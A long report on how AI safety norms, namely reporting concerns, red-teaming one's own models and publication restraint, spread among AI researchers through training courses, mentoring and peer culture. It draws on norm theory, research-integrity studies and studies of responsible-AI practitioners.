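# How Safety Norms Spread in AI Research Teams Through Training, Mentors and Peers

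## What safety norms are and how researchers can learn them

A safety norm in AI research is a team's shared expectation about what its members should do to prevent harm from the systems they build. For example, a team may expect its members to tell a manager when a test result looks dangerous, or to spend a week trying to break their own model before anyone else uses it. Companies and universities write some of these expectations into policies and teach them in courses. Researchers pick up others from supervisors and colleagues, often without being deliberately taught. For most of a century, philosophers and sociologists have studied how this happens, mainly among natural scientists and in ordinary firms. Controlled experiments on AI practitioners are scarce, so this report relies heavily on the older work.

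### Norms, rules and convictions

In everyday speech, a norm is whatever people usually do or approve of. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm more narrowly, as a rule that people prefer to follow only if two conditions are met, according to a review of *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The first is an empirical expectation, the belief that most others in the group follow the rule in this kind of situation. The second is a normative expectation, which *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, describes as a second-order belief, roughly a belief about what other people think one ought to do.

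A team that trains language models might have a handbook that requires everyone to attack a new model for a day before passing it on. Marta does it because she has to sign the release form, and she would stop if the form disappeared. She is following a rule. Deniz does it out of personal conviction. He thinks it is wrong to pass on a model that nobody has attacked, and he would spend the day on it in any team, even if nobody else did. Paul does it because the others do and because he expects them to think less of him if he skips it. He would stop if he found out that half the team signs the form without doing the work, or that nobody minds when someone skips it. Only Paul is following a norm in Bicchieri's sense. The three look alike on an ordinary day and behave differently only when the form changes, the team turns over or a deadline gets close.

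A small calculation shows why expectations matter. Suppose two researchers share a project. A day of attacking the model takes 3 points of effort from whoever does it and gives each of them 2 points of benefit, since a flaw would hurt both. If both do the work, each ends up with 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one does, that researcher ends up with −1 and the other gets 2. Each therefore does better by skipping, whatever the other does. Now suppose a norm makes anyone who skips while the other works lose 2 points through guilt or disapproval. If the other works, skipping now yields 0 and working yields 1, so working is better. If the other skips, skipping is still better. Bicchieri describes this as turning a mixed-motive game, in which private and common interests conflict, into a coordination game, in which each person does best by matching the others.

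The new game has two stable outcomes: everyone works or nobody does. A team can therefore have a norm that nobody follows, because each member would do the testing if the others did but believes that they don't. A manager who mistakes this inaction for indifference will try to persuade people that testing matters, when they need evidence that their colleagues are willing to do it too.

Some experimental evidence suggests that both expectations are needed. *Interplay of Social Norms Influences Action*, a summary of experiments from the environmental education association NAAEE, reports that people formed the strongest intentions to act when they believed both that others acted and that others approved. When only one of the two beliefs was favourable, the effect was the same as having no support at all. The experiments measured intentions and were not about laboratories, but they suggest that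 a statement of approval from leaders may not be enough on its own.

### Reporting, red-teaming and restraint

Three safety norms matter most here, and they are less alike than a company's list of values would suggest.

A researcher who reports a concern tells someone with the power to act, inside or outside the organisation, about a suspected wrong or danger. Colleagues seldom see this happen, because the report goes to a manager or a hotline, often in confidence. They see the aftermath, such as whether the person stayed on the project or got the next promotion. Any harm from reporting falls almost entirely on the researcher and can be serious, while the benefit is spread across users and the public, most of whom never hear about the report.

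Red-teaming means attacking or misusing one's own system to find its failures before others do. It produces records that colleagues can examine, such as a list of failures or the prompts that caused them. It takes time and can annoy whoever built the system. But a clever attack earns admiration, and the team benefits from finding the flaw early, so the researcher's interests and the team's are fairly similar.

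Publication restraint means delaying, trimming or withholding results, code or model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) because their release could cause harm. Researchers who practise it give up credit, which hurts most early in a career, for the benefit of strangers. Restraint is hard to see because it is an omission, and outsiders can't easily tell it from ordinary commercial secrecy. Researchers may not always be sure which of the two they are practising.

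These differences in visibility matter because, on Bicchieri's account, people form empirical expectations largely from what they see. A newcomer can watch colleagues red-team for a month and conclude that everyone does it, but may never learn that an officemate reported a concern last year.

### Routes of learning

Researchers can learn such norms in four ways. Formal training is instruction that an institution organises, such as a course, an onboarding session or an online module. Written policy covers handbooks, codes of conduct and release procedures. Mentoring is the guidance and example that a senior researcher gives a junior one over time. Peer culture is what colleagues of similar rank do, praise, tolerate and punish.

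Researchers mention all four routes when they explain how they learned about good practice. In Dialogic's *Open science survey results* (2025), respondents who ticked "other way" when asked how they had come to know open science mostly named courses, PhD training or university teaching. Many named colleagues, supervisors and research groups, and some named funders' requirements or institutional policy. These are free-text answers from a subgroup, so they show that the routes exist but are weak evidence of their relative strength.

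Interviews give a different ranking. For *How do researchers acquire and develop notions of research integrity?*, Satalkar and Shaw (2019) interviewed 33 biomedical researchers at five Swiss universities. Fourteen traced their sense of integrity to upbringing and early schooling, eleven to their own character, and twelve to their research environment, past experiences or role models. Seven described mentors who practised integrity under pressure and still did valuable work. Hardly any gave courses much credit. But 20 of the 33 had never had formal training in research integrity, and of the 13 who believed they had, eight meant courses in good clinical or laboratory practice, which cover different material. Because so few had taken a research integrity course, their views are weak evidence of what such courses can do. The participants were also volunteers, looking back over decades.

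The Swiss pattern fits what others report. Christensen, Freese and Miguel, two economists and a sociologist, write in *Transparent and Reproducible Social Science Research* (2019) that they never took a course on the ethos of research during their doctorates. They think most students absorb it from advisers, other faculty and fellow students, and they mention the worry that students learn bad practices the same way. One junior researcher whom Satalkar and Shaw interviewed had learned the proper way to do something in his methodology courses, and his supervisor then told him to do it differently. He wondered whether researchers become more comfortable with such departures as they become more senior.

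Organisation theorists call the wider process socialisation. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, Edgar Schein describes it as "learning the ropes" of an organisation or only some part of it. The distinction matters in a large AI company, where a recruit joins both a firm with published commitments and a team with its own habits. Recruits start learning before their first day, for example when an interviewer shrugs at a question about safety, and continue well after it.

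Van Maanen and Schein (1977), in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, set out the choices an organisation makes, knowingly or not, when it brings people in. It can train recruits as a group or one at a time. It can separate them from regular staff while they learn, or put them straight to work. It can affirm the identity they arrive with or try to strip it away. It can assign each newcomer to an experienced person in the same job (serial socialisation) or leave the newcomer with no predecessor to copy (disjunctive socialisation).

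The last choice is the most useful for thinking about safety. Serial socialisation tends to reproduce a team's existing habits, whether careful or careless. The first person in a new safety role has nobody to copy and must work out how to do the job, which can allow better practice but also drift. The theory is about organisations in general, and neither author developed it with research laboratories in mind. It does not estimate how large any of these effects are.

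Combined with Bicchieri's definition, it suggests that the routes teach different things. A policy or a course can make clear what the organisation demands, but it isn't good evidence of what colleagues do, which a newcomer will learn by watching them. Colleagues also help enforce norms. In *Managing Laboratory Work Through Skepticism*, Owen-Smith observed a neuroscience lab for 11 months and argued that scientists' doubts about each other's results, usually understood as a way of evaluating findings, also serve to monitor and control the people who produce them.

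### Why some conduct is hard to teach from a text

Tacit knowledge is another reason why documents can't fully teach safety norms. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have skill and judgement they can use but cannot fully put into words. A familiar example is knowing how to ride a bicycle.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge by following several laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser, the TEA laser. No scientist succeeded with written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had learned some crucial part of the knowledge through personal contact, and talking to a go-between who had never built the laser did not help. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how Western laboratories took about 20 years, until the summer of 1999, to successfully repeat Russian measurements of the quality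 factor of sapphire (roughly, how long a piece of it rings after a tap). He attributes at least part of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge, and suggests that a small addition to what experimenters put in their reports would help others repeat their work.

Much of red-teaming probably resembles laser-building. A manual can list known attacks, but deciding which of a model's odd answers to spend another hour investigating takes intuition, which people develop fastest by working beside someone who has it. The failure of the go-betweens suggests, by analogy, that an instructor who has never broken a system can teach little beyond the procedure.

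The comparison does not hold for judgements about danger. People who build a laser can easily tell whether it works. Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* that a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke. When he turned to gravitational-wave detectors, he found no such test, because the scientists were arguing about whether anyone had a working detector. Researchers face a similar problem when they wonder whether a worrying result is worth reporting, or whether a paper is too dangerous to publish. If nothing bad happens, the worry may have been groundless, or the precaution may have worked. Learners therefore calibrate their judgement against the people around them, and if those people are wrong, the learners won't find out from the work itself.

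### The norms researchers bring with them

Newcomers to an AI team seldom arrive blank. Many have a scientific training behind them, and it comes with norms of its own. The classic statement is by the American sociologist Robert Merton. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, named four:

- universalism: scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it;
- communism, which later writers call communality: findings belong to the community, and scientists share them;
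- disinterestedness: the institution holds scientists to the pursuit of knowledge, whatever their private motives;
- organised scepticism: scientists suspend judgement and examine every belief against evidence and logic.

Lecturers still teach Merton's norms as "the norms" of science, according to *Merton Redux* in Issues in Science and Technology. Merton thought that scientists pass these norms on "by precept and example", back them with sanctions, and to varying degrees make them part of their own conscience.

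Two of Merton's four norms bear directly on AI safety. Red-teaming closely resembles organised scepticism, so a researcher with a good scientific education should find it natural. Publication restraint, however, conflicts with communism. Merton called secrecy the "antithesis" of that norm and gave the example of Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Scientists admired Cavendish's talent and perhaps his modesty, but Merton held that the modesty was misplaced and that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when it serves no ulterior motive. Teaching restraint to people from universities therefore means asking them to make an exception to something they already believe.

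Merton also argued that fraud seemed so rare in science because fellow experts could check any result. He found no satisfactory evidence that science recruits unusually honest people, so he rejected what was later called a selection effect, a difference between groups that arises from who joined them. Christensen and colleagues regard his explanation as the most dated part of his essay, and point to the psychologist Diederik Stapel, who was able to invent data for years because nobody was checking. If Merton was right that scrutiny prevents fraud, though, his argument gives no reason to expect fraud to be rare at a company whose researchers do much of their work where outsiders cannot check it.

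### What scientists endorse, do and see others do

In *Normative dissonance in science*, Anderson, Martinson and De Vries (2007) examined whether scientists actually live by Merton's norms, using answers from 3,247 scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Of these, 1,479 were early-career researchers with recent postdoctoral training grants and 1,768 were mid-career researchers who had just won their first large grant. The adjusted response rates were 43% and 52%, respectively.

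The researchers took Merton's four norms and added two: self-governance by scientists, and judging colleagues by the quality of their work. They paired each norm with an opposing counter-norm, such as sharing findings with protecting them, or quality with quantity. Respondents gave each item three ratings from 0 to 2, for how far it should represent scientists' behaviour, how far it represented their own, and how far it represented what scientists typically do. The researchers then added up the scores and classed respondents as supporting norms and counter-norms roughly equally if the two totals were within one point of each other.

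Christensen and colleagues report that about 90% of respondents endorsed the norms more than the counter-norms, and another 7–8% were mixed. About 60–70% said they mainly followed the norms themselves. Only about 5–10% thought the same of other scientists, while 60–75% thought others mostly followed the counter-norms.

These numbers can be read in at least two ways. One is that respondents may flatter themselves, so their view of colleagues is nearer the truth. Christensen and colleagues lean this way and compare the method to research on bribery, where economists ask business owners what similar firms pay because nobody admits to paying bribes. Many scientists have also seen colleagues' lapses. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* (Veldkamp et al., 2016) cites a meta-analysis in which over 14% of scientists had witnessed serious misconduct by peers and up to 72% had witnessed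 questionable research practices, which weaken research without amounting to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

Alternatively, scientists may underestimate each other. Ferguson and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences*, asked social scientists how many people in their discipline had ever posted data or code online. The guesses were consistently lower than the rates respondents reported for themselves. Reported use of open-science practices had risen from 49% in 2010 to 87% a decade later, so people's impressions may have lagged behind a fast change. The comparison still relies on self-reports, but posting data leaves a public record, so it is harder to exaggerate than one's own disinterestedness.

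How to establish a norm depends on which reading is correct. If colleagues really do cut corners, publicising the facts will make matters worse. If they are better than their reputation, telling people so is easy and might be enough. Perception matters in both cases. The Center for Open Science's *Open Scholarship Survey* found that how much support researchers perceive in their field for an open-science practice predicts how often they carry it out, even after accounting for their own support for it. This is what we would expect from Bicchieri's definition, but it is only a correlation, and people who share their data may simply know more colleagues who do.

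It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI companies. The respondents were US health researchers surveyed in 2002, and the questions covered openness and fairness, not danger to the public. Two of the subgroup results are worrying because AI companies are for-profit firms in a very competitive field. Researchers in for-profit firms endorsed and followed the norms less than academics did, and scientists who saw their field as competitive were less attached to them. However, a firm's researchers would score badly on communality just by keeping trade secrets, and so would a researcher who withheld a result because it was dangerous.

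### Five levels of outcome

People can mean very different things when they say that a course or a mentor "works". It helps to separate five levels, illustrated here with the example of reporting a concern.

| Level | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether people know the rule and the procedure | A researcher can name the company's reporting channels |
| Attitude | Whether they think it right | She agrees that staff should report dangerous test results |
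| Intention | What they expect to do | Given an invented case, she answers that she would report it |
| Self-reported behaviour | What they recall doing | She answers that she reported a concern last year |
| Observed behaviour | What a record or an onlooker shows | The compliance office has her report on file |

Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. In the survey by Anderson and colleagues, the figure was 90% for attitude but 60–70% for self-reported behaviour, with the same people answering on the same items. The survey's ratings of other scientists measure empirical expectations and belong on none of the five levels. They are valuable for diagnosing a norm but unreliable as a record of conduct. A score for "commitment" to a norm may also capture attitude alone. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational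 culture* (2024) computed such a score for Merton's norms by asking how researchers should behave, and used it as one of several possible explanations for questionable research practices.

There is some disagreement about how high up the table a course should reach. Funders had required US training in the responsible conduct of research (RCR, the American name for the rules of honest and careful research) for two decades, but Satalkar and Shaw describe the evidence that it changes behaviour as inconsistent and weak. They also cite the ethicist David Resnik, who argued that evaluators should judge such training by awareness of norms, knowledge of good practice and decision-making, not by changed behaviour. That standard is fair to teachers, since a course is one influence among many, but it is less useful to a manager who has to know whether people will speak up.

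That manager needs evidence at the level of observed behaviour, which is more available for some of the three norms than for others. Red-teaming leaves logs and lists of failures that someone can count. Reports of concerns leave files, but these are usually confidential and omit the concerns that people kept to themselves. Evidence of publication restraint would be a paper that was never published and some record of why.

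## Designing a training course

An organisation can require courses more easily than any other way of spreading a safety norm. US science funders have required them for more than thirty years, and most of the evidence about teaching researchers to behave responsibly comes from those courses. They mainly cover honesty in research and include little about danger to the public, but anyone designing a course for an AI company faces many of the same choices.

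### How US funders came to require courses

Since 1990 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research, has required applicants for its training grants to run a programme on scientific integrity. At first an informal seminar was enough. The NIH gradually asked for more, and in 2009 it set a minimum of eight hours of face-to-face teaching and ruled out online-only plans.

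The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across the sciences, had few such requirements until 2007, when Congress unexpectedly added a short clause to the America COMPETES Act requiring the NSF to make universities plan "appropriate training and oversight" in responsible conduct for the students and postdocs on its grants. The NSF paid for a workshop on what good training looks like. The experts there concluded that online courses without an instructor are inadequate, that training people only once is not enough, that content should vary with field and career stage, and that lead scientists should help teach. The NSF publicised this advice but required none of it. From January 2010, a university only had to certify that it had a plan. An administrator in the grants office typically signed the certification, and the scientist leading the project usually took no part.

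Phillips, Nestor and colleagues (2017), in *America COMPETES at 5 years*, looked up the training plans of the 108 most research-intensive US universities and found 91 that they could analyse. At 75 of these universities (82%), at least some trainees could meet the training requirement entirely online. At 78 (86%), training once was enough, and nearly three-quarters of the plans required less than eight hours. Five universities let undergraduates comply by receiving a handout, without testing whether they had understood it. Many universities also offered face-to-face teaching but did not require it.

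Of these 91 universities, 89 also held NIH training grants, so they had the means to run the fuller courses that the NIH demanded. The most likely reason they asked less of NSF trainees is that the NSF's requirements were looser. Phillips and colleagues studied written plans, so their findings don't show what anyone learned. Still, if the head office of an AI company orders every team to "do safety training" without specifying what that involves, it should expect many teams to choose a short online module.

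### What courses change

Whether a course appears to work depends heavily on what evaluators measure. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Antes and colleagues pooled the results of 26 evaluations of ethics teaching in the sciences and found a modest benefit overall. In 2017, Watts and colleagues reported averages for different outcomes and course lengths.

| What Watts and colleagues averaged | Effect size | Number of effects |
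|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.78 | 27 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.39 | 47 |
| Moral judgement | 0.25 | 13 |
| Courses under 8 hours, all outcomes | 0.61 | 47 |
| Courses of 16 hours or more, all outcomes | 0.39 | 65 |

These effect sizes are the gain in average score divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.78 means the average participant scores higher than about 78% of people who have not taken the course. For an effect of 0.25, the figure is about 60%, and for a course with no effect it is 50%.

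Short courses score higher than long ones in the last two rows, but Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*, suspected that this reflects how the courses were tested. Knowledge is easier to raise than judgement, and evaluators may test short courses mainly on knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that length makes no difference and every course raises knowledge by 0.78 and judgement by 0.25. If evaluators test knowledge in eight out of ten short courses but only two out of ten long ones, and judgement in the rest, the short courses will average 0.67 and the long ones 0.36.

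Katsarov and colleagues analysed each kind of outcome separately, using 75 effect sizes from 30 studies. Knowledge improved most when learners worked individually and when they discussed ethical standards and applied them. Courses that improved attitudes, judgement or the other outcomes tended not to cover standards at all. The most effective approach was experiential learning, in which participants become emotionally involved in working out how to deal with a problem. Intellectual discussion of ethical problems, which many people consider the best way to teach ethics, was significantly less effective.

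These results come from comparing courses that differed in many ways. A teacher who leaves out the rules may also be more inventive, and a statistical adjustment can't fully separate the effects of the two. The "behaviour" category also mixes what people did with what they planned to do and how confident they felt about doing it.

Reviewers at Cochrane, an organisation best known for assessing medical evidence, were more sceptical. *Interventions to prevent misconduct and promote integrity in research and publication* (2016) included only studies with a comparison group. It covered 31 studies, 15 of them randomised trials, with 9,571 participants in total. Two-thirds of the studies were about plagiarism, and many of the participants were university students, not working researchers. The reviewers judged the studies too different to pool, so they gave no average effect size, and they rated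 the evidence as very low quality.

They found that training in research integrity had some effect on attitudes but a minimal or short-lived effect on knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the large gain in knowledge that Watts and colleagues reported. One possible explanation is that people do well on a test soon after a course and then forget the answers.

The more encouraging results in the Cochrane review concern specific tasks. Practical exercises in avoiding plagiarism, especially with software that detects copied text, generally reduced plagiarism among students, although not in every study. Two other studies found that the design of a journal's form for declaring authors' contributions affected how authors answered, including how truthfully. This suggests that redesigning a release form may be worth trying alongside a course at an AI company. The reviewers found no studies of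 training to prevent data fabrication, and none that measured change in an organisation.

### From intentions to actions

Few evaluators check what participants do after a course ends. Cenci, Correa and colleagues (2025) did so in *Fostering open science and responsible research practices*, which studied graduate students at a Brazilian university. The students took an online course with 85 hours of lectures, workshops and self-study on open science, which includes registering study plans in advance and sharing data. The researchers then searched for the students' names on the Open Science Framework, a public website where scientists post study plans and data. Of the 84 students who finished the course, 80 agreed to let the researchers use their data.

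After the course, noticeably more students intended to register their studies and publish their protocols. The number with accounts on the website rose from 7 to 78, but the instructors had invited students to open accounts during a workshop. Six months later the number of projects had risen only from 7 to 10. The researchers found no registrations, protocols, analysis plans, data sets or preprints from any participant at six or 12 months.

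The study had no control group, and it covered only one website, so it would have missed data that students posted elsewhere. Some students may also have had nothing ready to share within a year. Even so, a questionnaire on the last day would have made this course look like a success.

Teaching can sometimes change what people do. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* cites two randomised trials by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, an original and a replication, in which classes on animal ethics led students to eat less meat at a local restaurant. But reporting a manager's project is much riskier than ordering a different lunch, which a student can do at once and alone, so these trials provide little evidence about whether a course could lead researchers to report. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (Waples, Antes and colleagues,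 2009) pooled 25 evaluations and found minimal effects on perceptions, behaviour or awareness.

Bruton, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices*, tested a much smaller intervention. It was meant to work because people like to think of themselves as ethical and dislike contradicting themselves. The study randomly assigned 201 US researchers to one of two writing tasks, each taking three to five minutes. One group wrote about how they modelled integrity in their own work and how this fitted their core ethical standards. The control group wrote about why fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are wrong. Everyone then rated 15 questionable research practices from 1 to 7 for how defensible each was and how willing they would be to engage in it.

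The task did not work. Researchers who had written about their own integrity rated the practices slightly more defensible than the control group did (3.01 against 2.94) and were slightly more willing to engage in them (2.83 against 2.63), though neither difference was statistically significant. Bruton and colleagues suggest that the exercise may have encouraged rationalisation. In an exploratory analysis of participants who had mentioned harm to other people, those who wrote about their own integrity found the practices more defensible than the controls did (3.08 against 2.66).

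That last result came from one of several after-the-fact comparisons, so it may be due to chance. The control group had also just spent a few minutes condemning misconduct, which may have made them stricter than usual. Only about 7% of the researchers invited took part. The experiment gives course designers no reason to expect much from asking people to reflect on their integrity, though it does not show that doing so is harmful.

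### Training in AI companies

In industry, responsible AI (RAI) is the usual name for work on the fairness, transparency, safety and accountability of AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners, lists limited training, uneven support from organisations and a lack of interventions that fit people's daily tasks among the substantial barriers to this work.

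*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a technology organisation where training was available but had little effect. The researchers sat in on about 22 hours of governance meetings, project meetings and working sessions between April and November 2023, and interviewed staff. The organisation's committed governance team wrote templates and training modules, coached data scientists and followed up on their progress, but the data scientists mostly ignored the templates. One filled in the parts of a design template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its assessments afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied.

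Nahar and colleagues asked a data scientist what concerns a project might raise, and the data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". They suspect that news coverage is part of the cause. Practitioners had heard so much about bias by race and gender that they assumed a project involving neither was safe, and overlooked risks such as privacy violations. Engineers could make a similar mistake about safety if they associate the word with bioweapons and conclude that it has nothing to do with their data pipeline.

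These observations come from one organisation, and the researchers saw only meetings and working sessions. People may have talked more freely about risks elsewhere. But the governance team had done most of what a training manual would recommend, so a lack of information was probably not the main problem.

Nahar and colleagues then tried to get people's attention with "sticky stories", short accounts of harm that a participant's own system might cause. A language model wrote the stories, which the researchers designed to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. In one story, maintenance software learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing its repairs until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside.

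To avoid attracting only people who already cared about the subject, the researchers advertised a study of machine-learning evaluation and screened out applicants with a strong interest in RAI. They analysed results from 29 practitioners. In the first task, participants listed possible harms from their own projects without being given any stories. In the second, which covered a different kind of harm, some received sticky stories and others received ordinary stories of similar length that a language model had written from a simple prompt.

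| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on code generation, began by saying they did not really believe in responsible AI, spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. After reading the sticky stories, they called one of them very implausible but conceded that a model could be biased against code with non-English text. The few participants who already advocated responsible AI did about equally well with either kind of story.

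The comparison between the two kinds of story is fairly convincing, because the researchers assigned them at random and the differences were large. It is harder to say how much better sticky stories are than none, since everyone did the task without stories first and may have improved with practice. Extra minutes can also reflect confusion. After two months, nine participants answered a follow-up survey. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as stricter checks on training data, while the three who had read ordinary ones reported little change. These few self-reports are weak evidence of lasting change. The study measured whether people could think of harms but did not test whether they would report one against a manager's wishes.

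Companies have tried discussing cases too. Stoyanovich, de Paula and colleagues (2025), in *Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners*, developed workshops with Meta and ran them for staff in a range of roles. The workshops used interactive case studies that started from the people a system affects. Participants found them engaging and reported that they understood responsible AI better and felt more motivated to apply it. This suggests that staff at a large AI company will take such a workshop seriously, but it does not show whether their work changed.

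Microsoft has published the template its teams use to assess an AI product's impact before deployment, and it gives some staff the title of "RAI champion". Seven of the 29 practitioners in the story experiment also worked at organisations with established procedures, such as mandatory harm assessments and formal reviews. Several had come to see these as a burden, and one asked during the task, "Okay, is this the end of it?" A recruit who learns the procedure from colleagues like these may learn to get through it quickly. Onboarding should therefore explain what problems each form is meant to catch, preferably with an example of one it caught.

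### Choosing the content and format

A course needs to teach some rules, because researchers can't use a reporting channel they have never heard of. But the findings of Katsarov and colleagues suggest keeping that part short. They had expected clear rules might hold back people's judgement by letting them defer to the rules. This is a danger in AI safety, where a new model may do something that no rule covers. Mumford, Connelly and colleagues, in *A sensemaking approach to ethics training for scientists*, instead tried teaching strategies for making sense of an ethical problem. They reported preliminary evidence, from 59 doctoral students, that the approach was effective.

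The evidence conflicts on how emotional the cases should be. *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* (van den Hoven, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) reports that Watts and colleagues found better results with longer, moderately complex cases that were low in both emotion and realism. Katsarov and colleagues favoured emotional involvement, and the sticky stories were deliberately dramatic. Watts and colleagues pooled different outcomes, which may explain part of the disagreement. A case can also be written calmly and still involve the learner, if the learner has to make the decision.

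Too much drama can also make a story less relevant. Nahar and colleagues had a language model rate the stories, and it classed 98% of the ordinary ones as relevant but only 89% of the sticky ones, some of which were overly dramatic. A real near miss at the company is probably a better case than an invented disaster, because nobody can dismiss it as implausible.

A case for a team that trains language models might be set on the Thursday before a Monday release. A test suggests that the model gives usable help with making a dangerous pathogen, but the project lead thinks the test is faulty. Each participant writes down whom they would contact and what they would say, and the group then compares answers. The exercise combines individual and group work, as did the courses that earlier reviews favoured. It also avoids asking people how responsible they already are, which did not help in Bruton's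 experiment. Participants also learn what their colleagues would do, which matters if Bicchieri is right that people follow norms partly because they expect others to.

The same exercise could backfire if most of the group would stay silent. An instructor can reduce this risk by collecting the answers anonymously first. If most people say they would stay silent, the manager should find out why before showing the answers to everyone.

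Self-study suits the part of a course that conveys facts. It is cheap, people can do it in their first week, and a short quiz can check whether they know the channels. The experts at the NSF's workshop thought self-study alone was inadequate, and three reviews cited by Katsarov and colleagues favoured a mixture of online and face-to-face teaching. But eight hours of live teaching for a department of 200 people takes 1,600 hours of their time, close to a full working year for one person. It makes sense to use those hours for cases and practice, and leave facts such as phone numbers to the online module.

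Training only newcomers is cheaper than training a whole team, but a new employee who has just learned to stop a release over a bad test result will work with people who may never have taken the course. If they treat the idea as naive, the newcomer will probably drop it. Training everyone together shows each person that the others have heard the same message, and the workshop's advice to involve project leaders also supports this approach. The meta-analyses help only indirectly with this choice. Earlier reviews favoured groups from a single discipline, but Katsarov and colleagues could not confirm that, so a designer need not separate engineers from policy staff. A reasonable compromise is a short module for each newcomer and a regular session for the whole team.

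Several sessions are probably better than one. Watts and colleagues found that practice helped more when it was frequent and spread over the course, and the Cochrane reviewers found that gains in knowledge could be short-lived. The number of hours alone is a poor guide, since Cenci's students had 85 hours of material and shared almost nothing afterwards. A team has a better chance of acting on what it learns if it spends an hour on a fresh case every few months and ends each session by deciding on one change to its own work, although none of these studies tested that schedule.

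### What a course should achieve

Researchers have long disagreed about what would count as success. Van den Hoven and colleagues cite Michael Kalichman, a specialist in research ethics education, who observed that we don't know whether such education works. This is partly because courses have such different aims that their results are hard to compare. Another specialist, Nicholas Steneck, complained that the research community had no idea how to change researchers' behaviour. David Resnik would instead judge courses by awareness, knowledge and decision-making.

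A course is only one of many influences on behaviour, and there is also a statistical case for Resnik's view. Serious misconduct is rare, or at least few people admit to it. In one meta-analysis that the Cochrane reviewers cite, about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or manipulating findings. If a course halved this rate to 1%, a randomised trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and it would depend on their answering honestly. Few universities and no single AI team could run such a trial.

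The argument against aiming for awareness is that it may not change what researchers do. The Brazilian students' intentions improved, but their observable practices barely changed. By Resnik's standard, the course achieved at least part of its purpose, though someone who needs researchers to share data or report a dangerous test result would reasonably call it a failure.

Van den Hoven and colleagues propose evaluating courses at four levels, adapted from a model by Donald Kirkpatrick that many trainers use. The levels are reaction (whether participants found the course engaging and relevant), learning in the classroom, behaviour outside it, and results for the organisation and society. They found that evaluators rarely get as far as measuring behaviour. The published results of the Meta workshops mostly cover participants' reactions and their own estimates of what they had learned.

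A course's effect on awareness and judgement is easier to measure than its effect on behaviour, but evaluators often measure it badly. *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (van Loon, Crean and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 162 articles about evaluating such courses. Only 46 contained information about a measure described as validated, meaning there was evidence that it measured what it was supposed to. After checking these and four more that experts suggested, the reviewers found 15 measures that dealt with research practice and had any published evidence of reliability or validity. The evidence was strong for only three. Many evaluators who report that a course improved "ethical awareness" may therefore have little idea what their questionnaire measured.

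An AI company can avoid some of this difficulty by testing narrower skills. After a course on reporting, it can ask researchers to name the channels, pick out the worrying result from a set of test logs, and write the message they would send. If the researchers can't do this, the course needs work. If they can, but nobody reports anything during a year when tests turn up serious problems, more lessons are unlikely to help. The manager should find out what people think would happen to them if they spoke up.

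## Using mentors and supervisors

Researchers often look to their supervisors to judge what would happen if they spoke up. A supervisor decides when a result is good enough and whose doubts are worth investigating. Supervisors also write references and recommend people for promotion, which gives junior researchers a reason to copy them. According to *Has RCR training worked*, from the US Office of Research Integrity, Donald Kornfeld argued in 2012 that surveys had not shown that courses change researchers' behaviour. He recommended that institutions adopt policies to improve mentoring. Some evidence supports his advice, but nearly all of it is observational, and some suggests that mentors can make conduct worse.

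It is not always clear who the mentor is. For *Training Ph.D.s*, Ballou and Roff (2009) surveyed 3,534 NIH-funded scientists who had supervised doctoral students. About 54% preferred to call themselves advisors and 38% mentors, and most worked at universities that used several terms for the same role. A recruit at an AI company may similarly have a line manager, a technical lead and an onboarding partner, each of whom assumes another has explained how to raise a concern.

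### Helpful and harmful mentoring

The best-known evidence comes from the 2002 survey of NIH-funded scientists in which most respondents endorsed Merton's norms but doubted that their colleagues followed them. In *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research* (2007), Melissa Anderson and colleagues used other answers from the survey to examine how respondents' training and mentoring related to eight categories of problematic behaviour, including mishandling data, misusing funds and cutting corners. They analysed early-career and mid-career scientists separately, and adjusted for gender, field, type of doctorate and whether the degree was international.

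Early-career researchers whose mentors had discussed ethics or research with them, or had supported them personally, were less likely to behave badly. Those whose mentors had advised them on finances or professional survival were more likely to do so. Researchers with ethics training were more likely to report problems in handling data.

The results for training were more favorable among mid-career scientists. Those who had received both separate ethics courses and ethics teaching within other courses or research had lower odds of breaking policies, misusing funds and cutting corners. Ethics mentoring was associated with lower odds only of breaking policies.

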